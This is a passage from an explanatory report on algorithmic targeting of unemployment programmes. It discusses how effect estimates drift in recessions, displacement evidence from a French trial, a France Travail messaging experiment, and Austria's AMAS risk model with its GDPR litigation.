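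The simulated policy tree nevertheless relies on the link. It first splits people by whether they earned more than €1,044 in the past year. It then splits women below that amount by their occupation and by which of twelve types of regional labour market they live in. The tree strongly favours people in the west and in regions with good labour markets, and Goller and colleagues warn that it could widen the gap between east and west. It could also give places to the wrong people if a region's economy declined and nobody updated its type.

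### What can change after a model has learned

The number of extra jobs that an allocation rule produces is the sum, over all kinds of client, of

N(x) × a(x) × τ(x).

N(x) is the number of clients with characteristics x, a(x) is the share of them that the rule sends to a programme, and τ(x) is the programme's average effect on those it sends. The rule fixes a(x), but N(x) and τ(x) can change without any decision by the employment service.

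N(x) changes when different people register. The closures of spring 2020, for example, put many hotel and restaurant workers with steady work histories out of a job at once. If the programme's effect on each kind of person stays the same, the ranking remains correct, but a policy tree may send 300 people to a course with 100 places. If the old records contain few people like the new clients, the effect model has to extrapolate from people unlike them. A service can detect this change within weeks because it needs only the characteristics of new clients, not their later employment.

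τ(x) changes when the same programme does more or less for the same kind of person, for instance because the vacancies it prepared people for have gone. This is harder to notice. The intake looks the same as before, and the service must wait for results and compare participants with similar non-participants. A change in characteristics that nobody records can look the same. Someone with ten years' experience who loses a job in a boom may have been a weak worker, while someone with the same record who loses one in a recession may just have worked for a firm that closed.

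A programme can also change while its name or code in the records stays the same. The German programmes replaced older ones in 2009 and gave job centres much more freedom to adapt them to each participant. Goller and colleagues compare their results with earlier estimates for the older programmes. Training in how to apply for jobs had mostly negative effects in 2005, but the 2010 programme that absorbed it raised the average monthly employment rate by about two percentage points for women and three for men. Job centres using an effect model trained on the 2005 records might have avoided a programme that now worked. Some of the improvement may be due to a better economy or different participants, since the earlier studies covered other years and age groups.

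These changes also affect risk models. A model trained in a boom will underestimate how long people stay unemployed in a recession, but it may still rank them correctly if everyone's prospects worsen together. An effect model's ranking is more likely to become wrong, because it depends on the difference between two outcomes, and a recession may not reduce both by the same amount.

### A recession that reverses the ranking

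Suppose a service has 100 places in a placement programme and two groups of 100 clients each, former restaurant workers and former care workers. These invented figures show how many in each group find work within a year.

| Group | Normal year, without and with the programme | Gain | Recession, without and with the programme | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant workers | 40 and 60 | 20 | 15 and 18 | 3 |
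| Care workers | 45 and 57 | 12 | 42 and 52 | 10 |

In a normal year, the effect model rightly gives the places to the restaurant workers, and 60 + 45 = 105 people find work. If the places went to the care workers, only 97 would.

In the recession, restaurants stop hiring and the agency has little to offer their former staff. A rule learned in normal years still gives them the places, and 18 + 42 = 60 people find work. If the care workers had been given the places instead, 67 people would have found work, seven more than under the old rule. The programme's benefit has fallen by 17 jobs, from 20 to 3, but ten of those would have been lost to the recession however the service assigned the places.

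A risk model would rank the restaurant workers first in both years because they have the worse prospects. Its ranking would still be correct in the recession, but following it would result in the same loss of seven jobs.

Managers could not detect the mistake from the service's ordinary statistics. They would see that only 18% of participants found work, as they would expect in a bad year.

Real estimates can also go out of date, as they did for the Swiss computer courses that looked so effective in the 2003 data.

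### Programme effects in booms and recessions

There is no general rule for adjusting predictions to the business cycle. *New evidence how effective are active labour market programmes*, a commentary from What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, cites studies of Germany, Sweden and several other European countries in which programmes worked better when the labour market was weak. The centre's own review of employment training found little difference between weak and strong labour markets.

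*What works best when?* (2011) reached a similar result to that review. For four years, it followed everyone who was long-term unemployed in Sweden in 1993, during a recession, or in 1999, during a boom. In both periods, participants mostly did better than people who stayed openly unemployed.

Programmes might work better in a recession partly because the lock-in effect shrinks. Suppose participants do not search for work during a two-month course. A jobseeker with a 20% chance of finding work each month would forgo a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance of finding a job in that time. If the monthly chance falls to 5%, they would forgo only about 10%. A long course could therefore be a bad choice in a boom and a good one in a recession, even if it taught skills equally well in both.

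Recessions also change who takes part. What Works Growth suggests that programmes then get stronger participants, because all kinds of people lose their jobs.

The German results for women show the opposite, with larger gains in stronger markets. Both findings can be right, because the German programmes had almost no lock-in effect for a recession to reduce, and a placement service depends more directly on vacancies than a training course does. An employment service correcting its predictions for a recession would therefore need to know how each programme works, and the correction could differ between women and men.

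### Allocation rules that allow for change

A service can choose a rule that performs acceptably in several possible labour markets, instead of the one that performs best in the market its records describe. Statisticians call such a rule robust. One version looks for the rule π that solves

max over π of min over Q of E_Q[Y(π(X))].

Q stands for a possible labour market, and E_Q[Y(π(X))] is the policy value of the rule in that market. For each rule, the analyst finds the market in which that rule does worst, then picks the rule whose worst result is best. Someone must decide which markets count as possible. If the list includes only small departures from the past, the rule will be close to the ordinary one. If it includes every imaginable disaster, the rule may be too cautious to be very useful.

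The worst case for the restaurant and care workers is the recession, so this method gives all the places to the care workers. The result is seven more jobs in a recession but eight fewer in every normal year.

A less cautious version limits how far the service can fall short of the best choice in either market. If the programme helps everyone in a group equally on average, this version gives 53 places to restaurant workers and 47 to care workers. The service then loses just under four jobs compared with the best rule in either year.

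| Rule | Jobs lost in a normal year | Jobs lost in a recession | Average loss if one year in five is a recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| All places to restaurant workers | 0 | 7 | 1.4 |
| All places to care workers | 8 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 53 to restaurant workers, 47 to care workers | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

With one recession every five years, the ordinary rule loses the fewest jobs on average, and the cautious rule would do better only if more than half of all years were recessions. A government might still prefer the cautious rule if it thinks a job matters more in a recession, when people who miss out have fewer other chances.

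In the German estimates, women's gains from the placement service varied with local unemployment, while their gains from the programme for reducing impediments did not noticeably vary. A job centre that feared a downturn could prefer the steadier programme, but by these estimates women would work about 17 fewer days on average over three years. That difference could be due to chance, and a programme whose effects were similar across districts in 2010 might still do worse in a national recession.

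The service could avoid most of the loss in normal years by keeping one rule for normal times and another for recessions, and switching when vacancies fall below some level. But it can only learn the recession rule from an earlier recession, and the programmes may have changed since. It also has to recognise the downturn early, while an outcome such as days in work over three years takes three years to measure.

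### How a rule removes its own comparison group

Strict use of an allocation rule can make it impossible to re-estimate the effects regularly as the labour market changes, because analysts need to compare similar people inside and outside a programme. Goller and colleagues could make such comparisons because the nearly random German assignments, though inefficient, had left many similar people in different programmes. If a rule sends every woman in a certain group to the placement service, the next year's records will cover how these women fare with the service but include no similar women who went without it.

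Suppose that, before the rule, 30% of the group found work without the programme and 50% with it. After the rule comes in, everyone in the group attends, a recession begins, and only 35% find work. There are at least three possible explanations.

| What happened | Would have found work without the programme | Found work with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recession hurt everyone, and the programme works as before | 15% | 35% | 20 points |
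| The programme has become less useful | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| The programme now does harm | 40% | 35% | −5 points |

The third possibility is unlikely in a recession, but the new records fit all three equally well. If analysts simply add the new records to the old ones and retrain the effect model, the model will compare participants from the recession with non-participants from better years and estimate an effect of about five points, even if the true effect is still 20.

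The service may respond by dropping the programme for this group. New records will then contain no participants from the group, so the service can't discover that it was wrong. An estimate that is too high can last just as long, because everyone in the group attends the programme and nobody is left to show that people would have done as well without it.

Comparing people on either side of a cut-off helps a little. If the rule admits people who earned less than €10,000 last year, those who earned €9,900 and €10,100 should be similar in most ways apart from the programme. But this measures the effect only for people near the cut-off, and is little guide to the effect on someone who earned nothing. Caseworkers' overrides also lead to similar clients being assigned differently, but caseworkers may override the rule for the clients they know most about, which reintroduces confounding. A random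 holdout, in which the service continues to assign a small share of cases by lottery, is more reliable.

### Displacement in 235 French areas

Even a correct and recent estimate of a programme's effect on each participant can be a poor guide to its effect on total employment, because a participant may get a job that another jobseeker would otherwise have had. Economists call this displacement.

Suppose 100 people in a town are looking for work and employers will hire 30 of them this month, so each has a 30% chance of getting a job. Now 50 of them get counselling that makes their search twice as effective. Together, the 100 jobseekers now search as effectively as 150 did before, so the chance of a job falls to 30/150, or 20%, for those without counselling and rises to twice that, 40%, for those with it. Comparing the two groups would show a gain of 20 percentage points, even if a lottery had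 decided who got counselling, but employers would still hire only 30 people.

Employers may create some extra jobs when good candidates are easier to find. In the model in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012), they do so only to a limited degree, because each additional worker produces less than the one before. Displacement in the model is worst in a weak labour market, where hiring is limited mainly by how many jobs employers want to fill, so better searching mostly changes who gets them.

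They tested this in an experiment that began in 2007. The programme was for people under 30 with at least two years of higher education who had been out of work or underemployed for about six months or more. A private agency gave each participant a dedicated adviser, who was supposed to meet them every week. The agency received 25% of its fee at enrolment, 40% when the person signed a contract for more than six months, and the rest if they were still employed six months later.

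The researchers randomised in two steps. They first sorted the areas of 235 local employment offices into 47 groups of five similar areas, and within each group randomly assigned the areas to offer the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible jobseekers. They then selected individual jobseekers within each area at random, without using a model of risk or effect. This let them compare people who did not get the offer but lived near others who did with people in areas where nobody got it. The main analysis used 11,806 people who answered a survey after eight months and had not reported having a job at the start.

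| Outcome after eight months | People offered the programme, compared with others in the same areas | People not offered it, compared with areas without the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term contract of more than six months | +2.3 points | −1.3 points |
| Any stable job | +2.5 points | −2.1 points |

An ordinary trial would have produced only the middle column, and the programme would have looked like a success. The right-hand column suggests that much of the difference arose because jobseekers who did not get the offer did worse than they would have without the programme. In an area where half of the eligible jobseekers got the offer, the figures for long fixed-term contracts imply a total change of 0.5 × 2.3 − 1.3 = −0.15 points, which is close to zero.

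The evidence for displacement is weaker than the evidence for the direct gains. The loss of 1.3 points could be due to chance, and the loss of 2.1 points is only marginally significant. Displacement should also cause larger losses where a larger share of jobseekers is in the programme. The researchers did not detect this pattern, perhaps because the samples were too small.

Other results support the explanation. Losses tended to be larger in occupations where graduates competed mainly with other graduates and in weak labour markets, and were especially large in the most depressed areas after the recession began. According to *Job placement and displacement* (2013), a summary by the randomised-trial research network J-PAL, counselling helped participants find work sooner but did not raise employment in the long term. The researchers could not measure losses among less educated jobseekers,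 who were not eligible but may have competed for the same jobs.

Earlier studies disagreed about displacement. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a British programme for young people that found no significant harm to others, and a Danish study that found signs of substantial harm. Neither study randomised the share of jobseekers treated in each area.

### Why individual effects do not add up

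Displacement means that a person's outcome depends on how many other people get help. Write Y(1, s) for the outcome with the programme when a share s of the area's jobseekers attend, and Y(0, s) for the outcome without it. If attendance is random, the change in average employment compared with having no programme is

s × E[Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)] + E[Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0)].

The first term is the individual gain that an effect model estimates, multiplied by the share of people who attend. The second is how other people's attendance changes a jobseeker's chances without the programme. An allocation rule that adds up predicted effects leaves out the second term.

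This omission can change who should get the places. For example, a hypothetical service could give 100 places to either law graduates or care assistants.

| Who gets the places | Predicted extra jobs among participants | Jobs other people lose | Net extra jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law graduates | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Care assistants | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The effect model ranks the graduates first because they gain more individually. But they compete for a few posts, while care homes have unfilled vacancies. The rule therefore produces three fewer jobs than the alternative, and its evaluation will show ten extra jobs when there are only two. The eight people who lose out may be missing from the data if they belong to groups the programme does not cover.

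A random holdout of individual jobseekers cannot reveal displacement, because it compares people who compete in the same labour market. The same applies to the Rhode Island lottery, where some of the selected claimants' higher earnings may have come at the expense of claimants who were not selected. Measuring displacement requires varying the number of programme places between areas, as the French researchers did.

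Displacement could also explain some of the findings that programmes have larger effects in weak labour markets. If displacement is stronger in recessions, comparing participants with non-participants will exaggerate a programme's benefits most when jobs are scarce. Some of these studies may have measured how well participants competed with other jobseekers for the same jobs.

The problem grows with the number of places. Goller and colleagues assume that participants do not affect anyone else, which is plausible for the programmes as they were in 2010. About 4% of their sample used the placement service, but only about 1% of the full population did, because the sample includes one in five non-participants. In their simulation without a limit on places, 67% of the sample is assigned to this service. The predicted average of 222 days in work assumes that private agencies could find jobs for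 all these people as easily as they did for a few, without the jobseekers taking jobs from one another.

### Testing a targeting rule directly

The Flemish, Swiss and German rules existed only in simulations. Caseworkers ignored the recommendations in the 2005 Swiss trial, so it could not show whether the recommendations were good. A more recent French trial avoided that problem by sending automated messages straight to jobseekers.

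For *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026) worked with France Travail, the French public employment service. In October 2023, the service invited 375,000 jobseekers to take an online survey that asked, among other things, how likely they thought they were to find a job within three months. The 52,465 who answered that question and were looking for work entered the trial.

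The targeting used an algorithm that researchers had trained on earlier surveys to predict the gap between a person's expected and actual chances of finding a job. The algorithm was neither a risk model nor an effect model. It classified 17,073 people as pessimists and the other 35,392 as optimists.

In the control group, optimists expected a 59% chance of finding a job within three months, and 31% found one. Pessimists expected a 16% chance, and 19% found one. The "pessimists" were therefore nearly right on average. They differed from the others mainly in that they had worse job prospects and were aware of it.

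The researchers wrote two kinds of message. An occupational message suggested four related occupations the person could also apply in. A motivational message encouraged people to search more and aim for better-paid jobs. It mentioned that half of jobseekers search for at least ten hours a week. People whose lowest acceptable wage was below the median for their occupation and region also saw that median.

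A fifth of each group received neither message. The remaining pessimists were split at random between the two messages. The remaining optimists could receive only the occupational one, because the researchers feared that encouragement might make their expectations even more unrealistic. About two-thirds of those offered a message agreed to see it, and the results cover everyone offered one, including those who declined.

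| Group and message | Effect on finding a job within 12 months |
|---|---|
| Pessimists, motivational | +2.2 points |
| Pessimists, occupational | +1.8 points |
| Optimists, occupational | About zero |

Without a message, 40.7% of pessimists found work within a year. The motivational message also led pessimists to search 0.9 hours more per week and raised the lowest wage they would accept by 1.9%, according to a follow-up survey that about a quarter of participants completed. Optimists who received the occupational message sent more applications, particularly in the suggested occupations, but were no more likely to find a job.

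The researchers had expected pessimists to need encouragement more than new occupations. But the two messages raised pessimists' employment by similar amounts, with a difference of 0.4 points that is well within chance. The occupational message may even have helped pessimists more than the group it was meant for. Pessimists who got it did not apply more in the suggested occupations, though they sent more unsolicited applications to firms.

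Crépon, Frot and Gaillac argue that matching the message to the person still matters for job quality. Among pessimists with low wage demands who found work, the motivational message raised the share earning more than their original minimum by 5.3 percentage points. The occupational message may have made pessimists who found work less likely to get permanent jobs. Both results are only marginally significant, and the people who found work may differ between the groups compared.

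The claim that encouragement works best for people who search little is also uncertain. The message raised employment by 2.9 points among pessimists who had searched for less than ten hours a week and by 0.7 points among the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimate that roughly 200 extra people would be in work by applying the 2.9-point effect to all 6,800 or so pessimists assigned the motivational message. Using the average effect of 2.2 points gives about 150, which is still a good result for a message that costs almost nothing to send.

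The trial cannot show whether France Travail was right to withhold encouragement from optimists, because none of them received it. To test the whole targeting rule, a service would have to try both messages in both groups. It could then compare how many people find work if everyone gets the same message with how many do if each group gets the message the rule recommends. This comparison needs no assumption about unrecorded confounding, and the service can repeat the test when the labour market changes.

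However, the design does not measure displacement, because the participants were a small fraction of French jobseekers and the researchers randomised individuals rather than areas. The motivational message makes people search harder, which produced winners and losers in the example of the town with 30 jobs. If France Travail sent it to every pessimist in the country, some recipients might take jobs that would otherwise have gone to other jobseekers, including other recipients.

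## Austria: a risk model used to ration support, and five years in court

Austria's public employment service, AMS, planned to use a risk model to decide how to divide its programme budget among jobseekers. It would spend the most on those with middling prospects and less on those with the best and worst prospects. The model, called AMAS and widely known as "the AMS algorithm", predicted people's chances of finding work but not how much support would change those chances. The data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020. The courts took five years to reach a final ruling that the ban was unlawful, and by then the project had ended.

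### Two predictions and three groups

AMS began developing AMAS in 2016 and wanted all caseworkers to use it from January 2021, according to Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), a ruling by Austria's Supreme Administrative Court. The inputs were age group, sex, citizenship, education, health impairments, care duties, type of occupation, employment history, the regional labour market and how long the person had been registered. The employment history covered four years and included courses and subsidised jobs, according to a script AMS wrote for caseworkers. The inputs did not include motivation, debts, addiction or housing.

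*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) uses technical papers, policy documents and AMS's answers to official inquiries to reconstruct how AMAS worked. The system made a short-term and a long-term prediction for each person and used them to sort people into three groups.

| Group | Predicted chance of unsubsidised work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
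| A (high) | Over 66% for at least 90 days' work in the next 7 months | Fewer programmes |
| B (medium) | Everyone else | Most of the programme budget |
| C (low) | Under 25% for at least 180 days' work in the next 24 months | Fewer AMS programmes, and supervision by an outside organisation |

AMAS used separate models for people with complete employment records, people with gaps in them, people with a "migration background" and young adults. Each had versions for 12 points in a spell of unemployment, from the first day to the 48th month, so AMAS could put someone in group C on the day they registered. Because AMAS made two predictions, it had 2 × 4 × 12 = 96 models in total. AMS said jobseekers under 25 would get full support whatever their group.

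AMS and its contractor explained the cut-offs differently. In its documentation, the contractor described a statistical rule that balanced correct predictions of success against correct predictions of failure. AMS later told the equal treatment ombud that it had chosen the cut-offs so that errors would mostly end up in group B, where people kept their access to programmes.

### What a negative coefficient means

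The documentation, Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, describes the model's categories and how it calculated people's chances. It presents the calculation as a logistic regression, though AMS later clarified that this was a simplified version of the procedure it really used. The formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z is a constant plus a coefficient for each of the person's characteristics. A negative coefficient lowers the score.

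In the published short-term model, the coefficient for women was −0.14. The model also made deductions for being over 50 and for citizenship of a non-EU country. It counted care duties only for women, which the head of AMS justified by saying that, in the data, they barely affected men's job prospects.

The negative coefficient for women can increase or reduce the help a woman gets, depending on her score, although many people took it to mean that women would get less. Suppose a man's short-term score is 68%. An otherwise identical woman scores about 65%, so she falls into group B and keeps her access to programmes while he loses his. Near the lower cut-off, the effect is the opposite. If the long-term model made the same deduction, a man with 26% would be in group B and an otherwise identical woman, with about 23%, would be in group C.

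The coefficients also differed between models. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, list those for young adults.

| Characteristic | Coefficient for young adults |
|---|---|
| Vocational qualification, compared with basic schooling | +1.10 |
| Woman | +0.20 |
| Care duties (women only) | −1.05 |
| Health impairment | −0.82 |
| Weakest type of regional labour market, compared with the strongest | −0.71 |
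| Earlier support programme | −0.48 |
| Earlier training programme | −0.31 |
| Earlier subsidised job | −0.13 |

If a young man scores 70%, an otherwise identical woman without care duties scores 74%, and one with care duties scores 50%. A young father who looks after his child still scores 70%.

Each coefficient shows that people with a characteristic reached the employment target less often than people who were alike in the other recorded characteristics, but not why. Employers may have discriminated against them, or the two groups may have differed in ways the data do not record. The three coefficients for earlier programmes are all negative, but confounding could explain that even if the programmes did no harm.

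### Why help the middle group most?

AMS argued that expensive programmes did not significantly improve the job prospects of groups A and C, so they were not cost-effective for either group. This is plausible for group A, since people who will soon find work anyway have little to gain. The claim about group C needs evidence, because its members have the most room to improve.

The justification Allhutter and colleagues found was AMS's own experience, and they report no estimates of how much programmes helped each group. The developers published figures on how often the model's predictions came true, but such figures for a risk model don't show whom a programme would help.

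These invented figures show what such a model leaves out.

| Per 100 people | Find work with the usual support | Would find work without it | Jobs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Group C | 20 | 8 | 12 |

A risk model trained on these people's records would correctly predict job-finding rates of 55% and 20%. Support does more than twice as much good in group C, but AMS might conclude from these predictions that it is wasted there. If AMS then withdrew the support, only eight people in group C would find work, and the next version of the model would predict an even lower rate for the group.

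Achterhold and colleagues point out that AMAS scores did not estimate a person's chances without support, because the training data came from people whom caseworkers had been helping in the usual way.

Austria's Ombudsman Board, which investigates complaints about public bodies, objected that if the predictions of poor prospects were correct, AMS had failed to improve those people's chances. But the Board was also inferring the effect of support from a prediction of outcomes. In the table, support more than doubles group C's prospects, even though they remain poor.

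If a programme adds the same amount to everyone's z, the logistic curve gives people in the middle the largest gains, which may make them look like the natural choice. Adding 0.5, for example, raises a 50% chance of finding work by 12 percentage points, a 20% chance by 9 and an 80% chance by 7. The person at 20% still gains three-quarters as much as the person at 50%. An effect model would have to test whether the programme does add the same amount to everyone's z.

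Evidence from other countries does not support a general rule. The Flemish findings on counselling fit AMS's claim about group C, but the gains from training in Flanders and from the German programmes are evidence against it. In the Swiss simulation of Austria's plan, putting the middle group first had no advantage.

To test the claim for Austria, analysts would have to sort past clients into the three groups and estimate each programme's effect within each. Years after AMS had settled on its strategy, WIFO (2022), an evaluation of Austrian programmes, took the first step by reconstructing the groups for people unemployed between 2014 and 2017.

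### How accurate was AMAS?

The developers reported precision, the share of people placed in a group who turned out to belong there. It was 80–84% for group A and 81–91% for group C. Up to about a fifth of the people placed in group C would therefore have found six months' work within two years, although the model predicted they would not.

Allhutter and colleagues object that the developers gave figures for only a few of the models and none for group B. They also show that precision doesn't count the people a model misses. Suppose 30 of 100 people belong in group A. One model puts 30 there, of whom 24 belong. Another puts only ten there, of whom eight belong. Both have a precision of 80%, but the first misses six people who belong in group A and the second misses 22.

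Achterhold and colleagues were the first to test AMAS on independent data. They used a survey of people who registered as unemployed in Vienna between April and September 2014, linked to official employment records. They selected 678 people under 25, set aside 30% for testing, and applied the published young-adult model to predict who would work for at least 90 days in the next seven months. Young people could only be in group A or group B, because AMS did not allow outside supervision for them.

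| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct predictions overall | 67% |
| People placed in group A who found work | 50% |
| People who found work whom the model had placed in group A | 15% |
| People who did not find work whom the model had placed in group A | 7% |

Only about a third of these young people found work, so a rule that put everybody in group B would have been about as accurate as AMAS, which was right 67% of the time. The developers had reported a precision of 73% for young adults, but in this small test only half of the people AMAS put in group A reached the target. These figures imply that group A contained only about 20 people, so the true precision could easily be 20 points higher or lower.

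The audit also found a gender difference other than the one the public debate had focused on. Women in the test group were 9 percentage points more likely than men to find work. The model exaggerated this difference and was 19 points more likely to put women in group A. The reported figures imply that it put about 21% of women and 2% of men there. Among people who did not find work, it was also 19 points more likely to wrongly place women in group A. It would have denied these women help because it overestimated their chances of finding work.

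However, AMS had said that people under 25 would get full support whatever their group, so nobody should have lost a place because of these errors. They are better evidence of risks in the method than of the harm AMAS would have done, and they may not apply to older jobseekers, for whom the published model lowered women's scores. Achterhold and colleagues also had to approximate some inputs. For example, they treated any woman with a child as having care duties, because AMS had not published its definition.

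Their table also describes the coefficients as base-10 logarithms, whereas the formula needs natural ones. This may be an error in the note, since the sizes are more plausible as natural logarithms. If the values are in base 10, the audit used coefficients that were too small, so the scores would have been too close to 50% and too few people would have reached group A.

The auditors tried several ways of reducing the gender gap. Training a new model on the Viennese data made it larger, with women 30 points more likely than men to be in group A. Setting different cut-offs for women and men, to make their error rates similar, reduced the difference in group A membership from 19 points to 2 and the difference in wrongful placements from 19 points to 4.

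Achterhold and colleagues consider the drop in overall accuracy, from 67% to 64%, tolerable. But the errors became more equal partly because the model made more of them. Precision fell from 50% to 38%, and the share of people without work whom the model wrongly put in group A rose from 7% to 11%.

### "Harsh reality" and the caseworker's final say

Disadvantaged groups did have worse chances in the labour market, and AMS told its critics that AMAS only captured this "harsh reality". AMS also stated that employment history influenced the score more than any other characteristic, and that the model used characteristics that already helped to define the target groups for AMS programmes.

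A service could use an accurate description of discrimination to give people extra help, as VDAB does when it gives priority to those furthest from work. AMS planned to spend less on people with low scores. If employers' discrimination pushed someone's score below 25%, that person could also lose access to training. AMS once pointed to a policy of equal funding for women and men as a protection against this, but according to Allhutter and colleagues, the policy was later discontinued.

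AMS's other reply was that caseworkers made the decision. In a 2019 leaflet, *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem*, the ministry responsible for employment (BMASGK) said that the model "suggests" a group and promised that a research institute would evaluate the system's introduction. AMS expected caseworkers to correct the score when they knew of things the model left out, such as motivation or social skills. It also told the Ombudsman Board that caseworkers' own estimates of clients' prospects tended to be more pessimistic than the model's.

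Allhutter and colleagues see a contradiction in AMS's aims. AMS wanted AMAS to save time, but also wanted caseworkers to explain the score to each client, discuss it and correct it where necessary, which takes longer than accepting the score. A caseworker would also find it hard to tell when the score was wrong. The model had only two categories for occupation, production and services, and only one yes-or-no question about health.

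Jobseekers would have had few ways to challenge their classification. They could ask a caseworker to record that they disagreed, but Allhutter and colleagues found no formal procedure in the documents for demanding a justification. Jobseekers also could not change most of the inputs, such as age or past unemployment. Even a full list of coefficients would have shown them how the model calculated their score, but not why people like them had fared badly.

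### The ban and the first reversal

The caseworker's role became the main issue in court because Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their health or performance at work.

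The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A law that authorises such decisions must protect people's rights, at least by letting them obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

In August 2020, the data protection authority banned AMS from using AMAS from 1 January 2021 unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. It did so because the law on AMS set out general tasks but did not specifically authorise profiling, which creates new information about a person, and because AMAS made automated decisions. AMS's internal guidelines left the final decision to caseworkers, but nobody outside AMS could enforce them, and caseworkers might sometimes rely on the score alone.

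AMS appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, which overturned the ban on 18 December 2020. The court held that the law already allowed AMS to process these data to assess people's prospects, whether a person or a computer did the assessing. It also read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human involvement. The court found that the article did not apply because AMS required caseworkers to discuss the score with the client, record any disagreement and then decide.

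The authority had warned that caseworkers with little time for each client would routinely accept the score. The court did not examine this, because it considered whether AMS could ensure that staff followed the rules to be a separate question. The authority appealed to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof.

### The SCHUFA judgment

While that appeal was pending, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA sends its scores to banks, which decide whether to lend, so it could argue that it made no decisions about anyone.

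On 7 December 2023, the EU court rejected this argument. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low.

The EU court was concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in people's protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under the rules for automated decisions, and the bank usually could not, because it did not know how the score was calculated.

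Under AMAS, unlike in the SCHUFA case, AMS would both calculate the score and decide on support, so a jobseeker could ask the same organisation about both. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof still applied the SCHUFA rule when it decided the appeal two weeks after that judgment, on 21 December 2023. Calculating the score was already an automated decision if the score largely determined a jobseeker's group and this significantly affected the person. The caseworker's formal right to decide did not change that, nor had the bank's in the SCHUFA case.

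The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sided with AMS on two points. It agreed that existing law was clear enough to allow AMS to use these data, including health data, to assess job prospects. It also found that advising jobseekers is a service, not an exercise of state authority, so a stricter Austrian rule on data processing by public authorities did not apply. Only the question about Article 22 remained open.

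The lower court had not established the facts needed to answer that question. It had found that training and guidelines would stop caseworkers from accepting the score uncritically. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof accepted that the score might therefore not be the only basis for the decision, but it could still be the decisive one. The lower court needed to find out what other factors caseworkers considered, how much weight these carried, and how AMS intended caseworkers to use the score. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof therefore set aside the 2020 judgment and sent the case back for a hearing.

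If AMAS made automated decisions, AMS would need a law that authorised them and protected jobseekers' rights. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof saw no such provision in the law on AMS, but left open whether another legal rule might be enough.

### The 2025 ruling and the test for human involvement

On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again decided in favour of AMS and annulled the ban. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the court ruled this way because caseworkers kept meaningful authority over the decision and could override the score. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a summary by an EU research agency, adds that caseworkers could use further information when overriding it. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the data protection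 authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

AMS had planned several safeguards to make this authority effective in practice. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a set of slides on AI in public administration, lists a compulsory conversation with the client, training to avoid bias, an ombuds office and monitoring to detect caseworkers who routinely accepted the score. AMS also told caseworkers to treat the score as a second opinion, because it left out things they could learn only by talking to the client.

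These safeguards show what caseworkers were allowed and expected to do, but not how much the score would have influenced them. The compulsory use planned for 2021 never began, so there was no record of ordinary decisions to examine. Caseworkers in the two Swiss trials did not react as planned, which suggests that such influence is hard to predict.

Counting overrides would not settle the matter either. Suppose AMAS puts 100 clients of each of two offices in group C.

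| Clients whom caseworkers put in group C | Office 1 | Office 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If they do not see the score | 93 | 60 |
| If they see the score | 95 | 95 |

Caseworkers in each office override the score in only five cases. In office 1 they would have made nearly all the same decisions without the score, while in office 2 it puts 35 more people in group C. The override rate is the same even though the score is much closer to being decisive in office 2. A service could measure this difference by hiding the score in randomly chosen cases, as the Fribourg trial did. The Austrian courts did not require such a test.

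Article 22 also leaves out much of what critics objected to in AMAS. A service can satisfy it by giving caseworkers real discretion, even if the model is inaccurate or the strategy sends help to the wrong people. A ruling that AMAS complied with the article therefore doesn't establish that group B would have gained most from support. Other laws, including the EU AI Act, which sets duties for high-risk systems, deal with some of these problems.

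AMS had to delete all the AMAS data in 2020, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the project is "definitively dead". Eurofound nevertheless describes the ruling as supporting the continued use of AMAS.

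## Poland and Sweden: systems that decided access to support

AMS never made AMAS compulsory, so the Austrian courts had to judge its influence on caseworkers in advance. Poland and Sweden put similar systems into everyday use. Polish job centres sorted jobseekers with a scored questionnaire from 2014 to 2019, and caseworkers almost never changed the result. Since 2020, the Swedish service has used a risk model to help decide who can join the job-matching programme Rusta och matcha. Sweden's privacy authority began reviewing it in November 2026. As far as anyone knows, neither system predicts how much a programme would help a person.

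### The Polish questionnaire

Poland's parliament introduced profiling in an act of March 2014, and the labour minister issued detailed rules that May, as the country's ombudsman later set out in a court application (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, 2016). Supporters said an algorithm would standardise assessments across the country and make spending "rational" and "efficient", according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2020). It was also supposed to stop job centres from giving better-skilled jobseekers preferential access to programmes.

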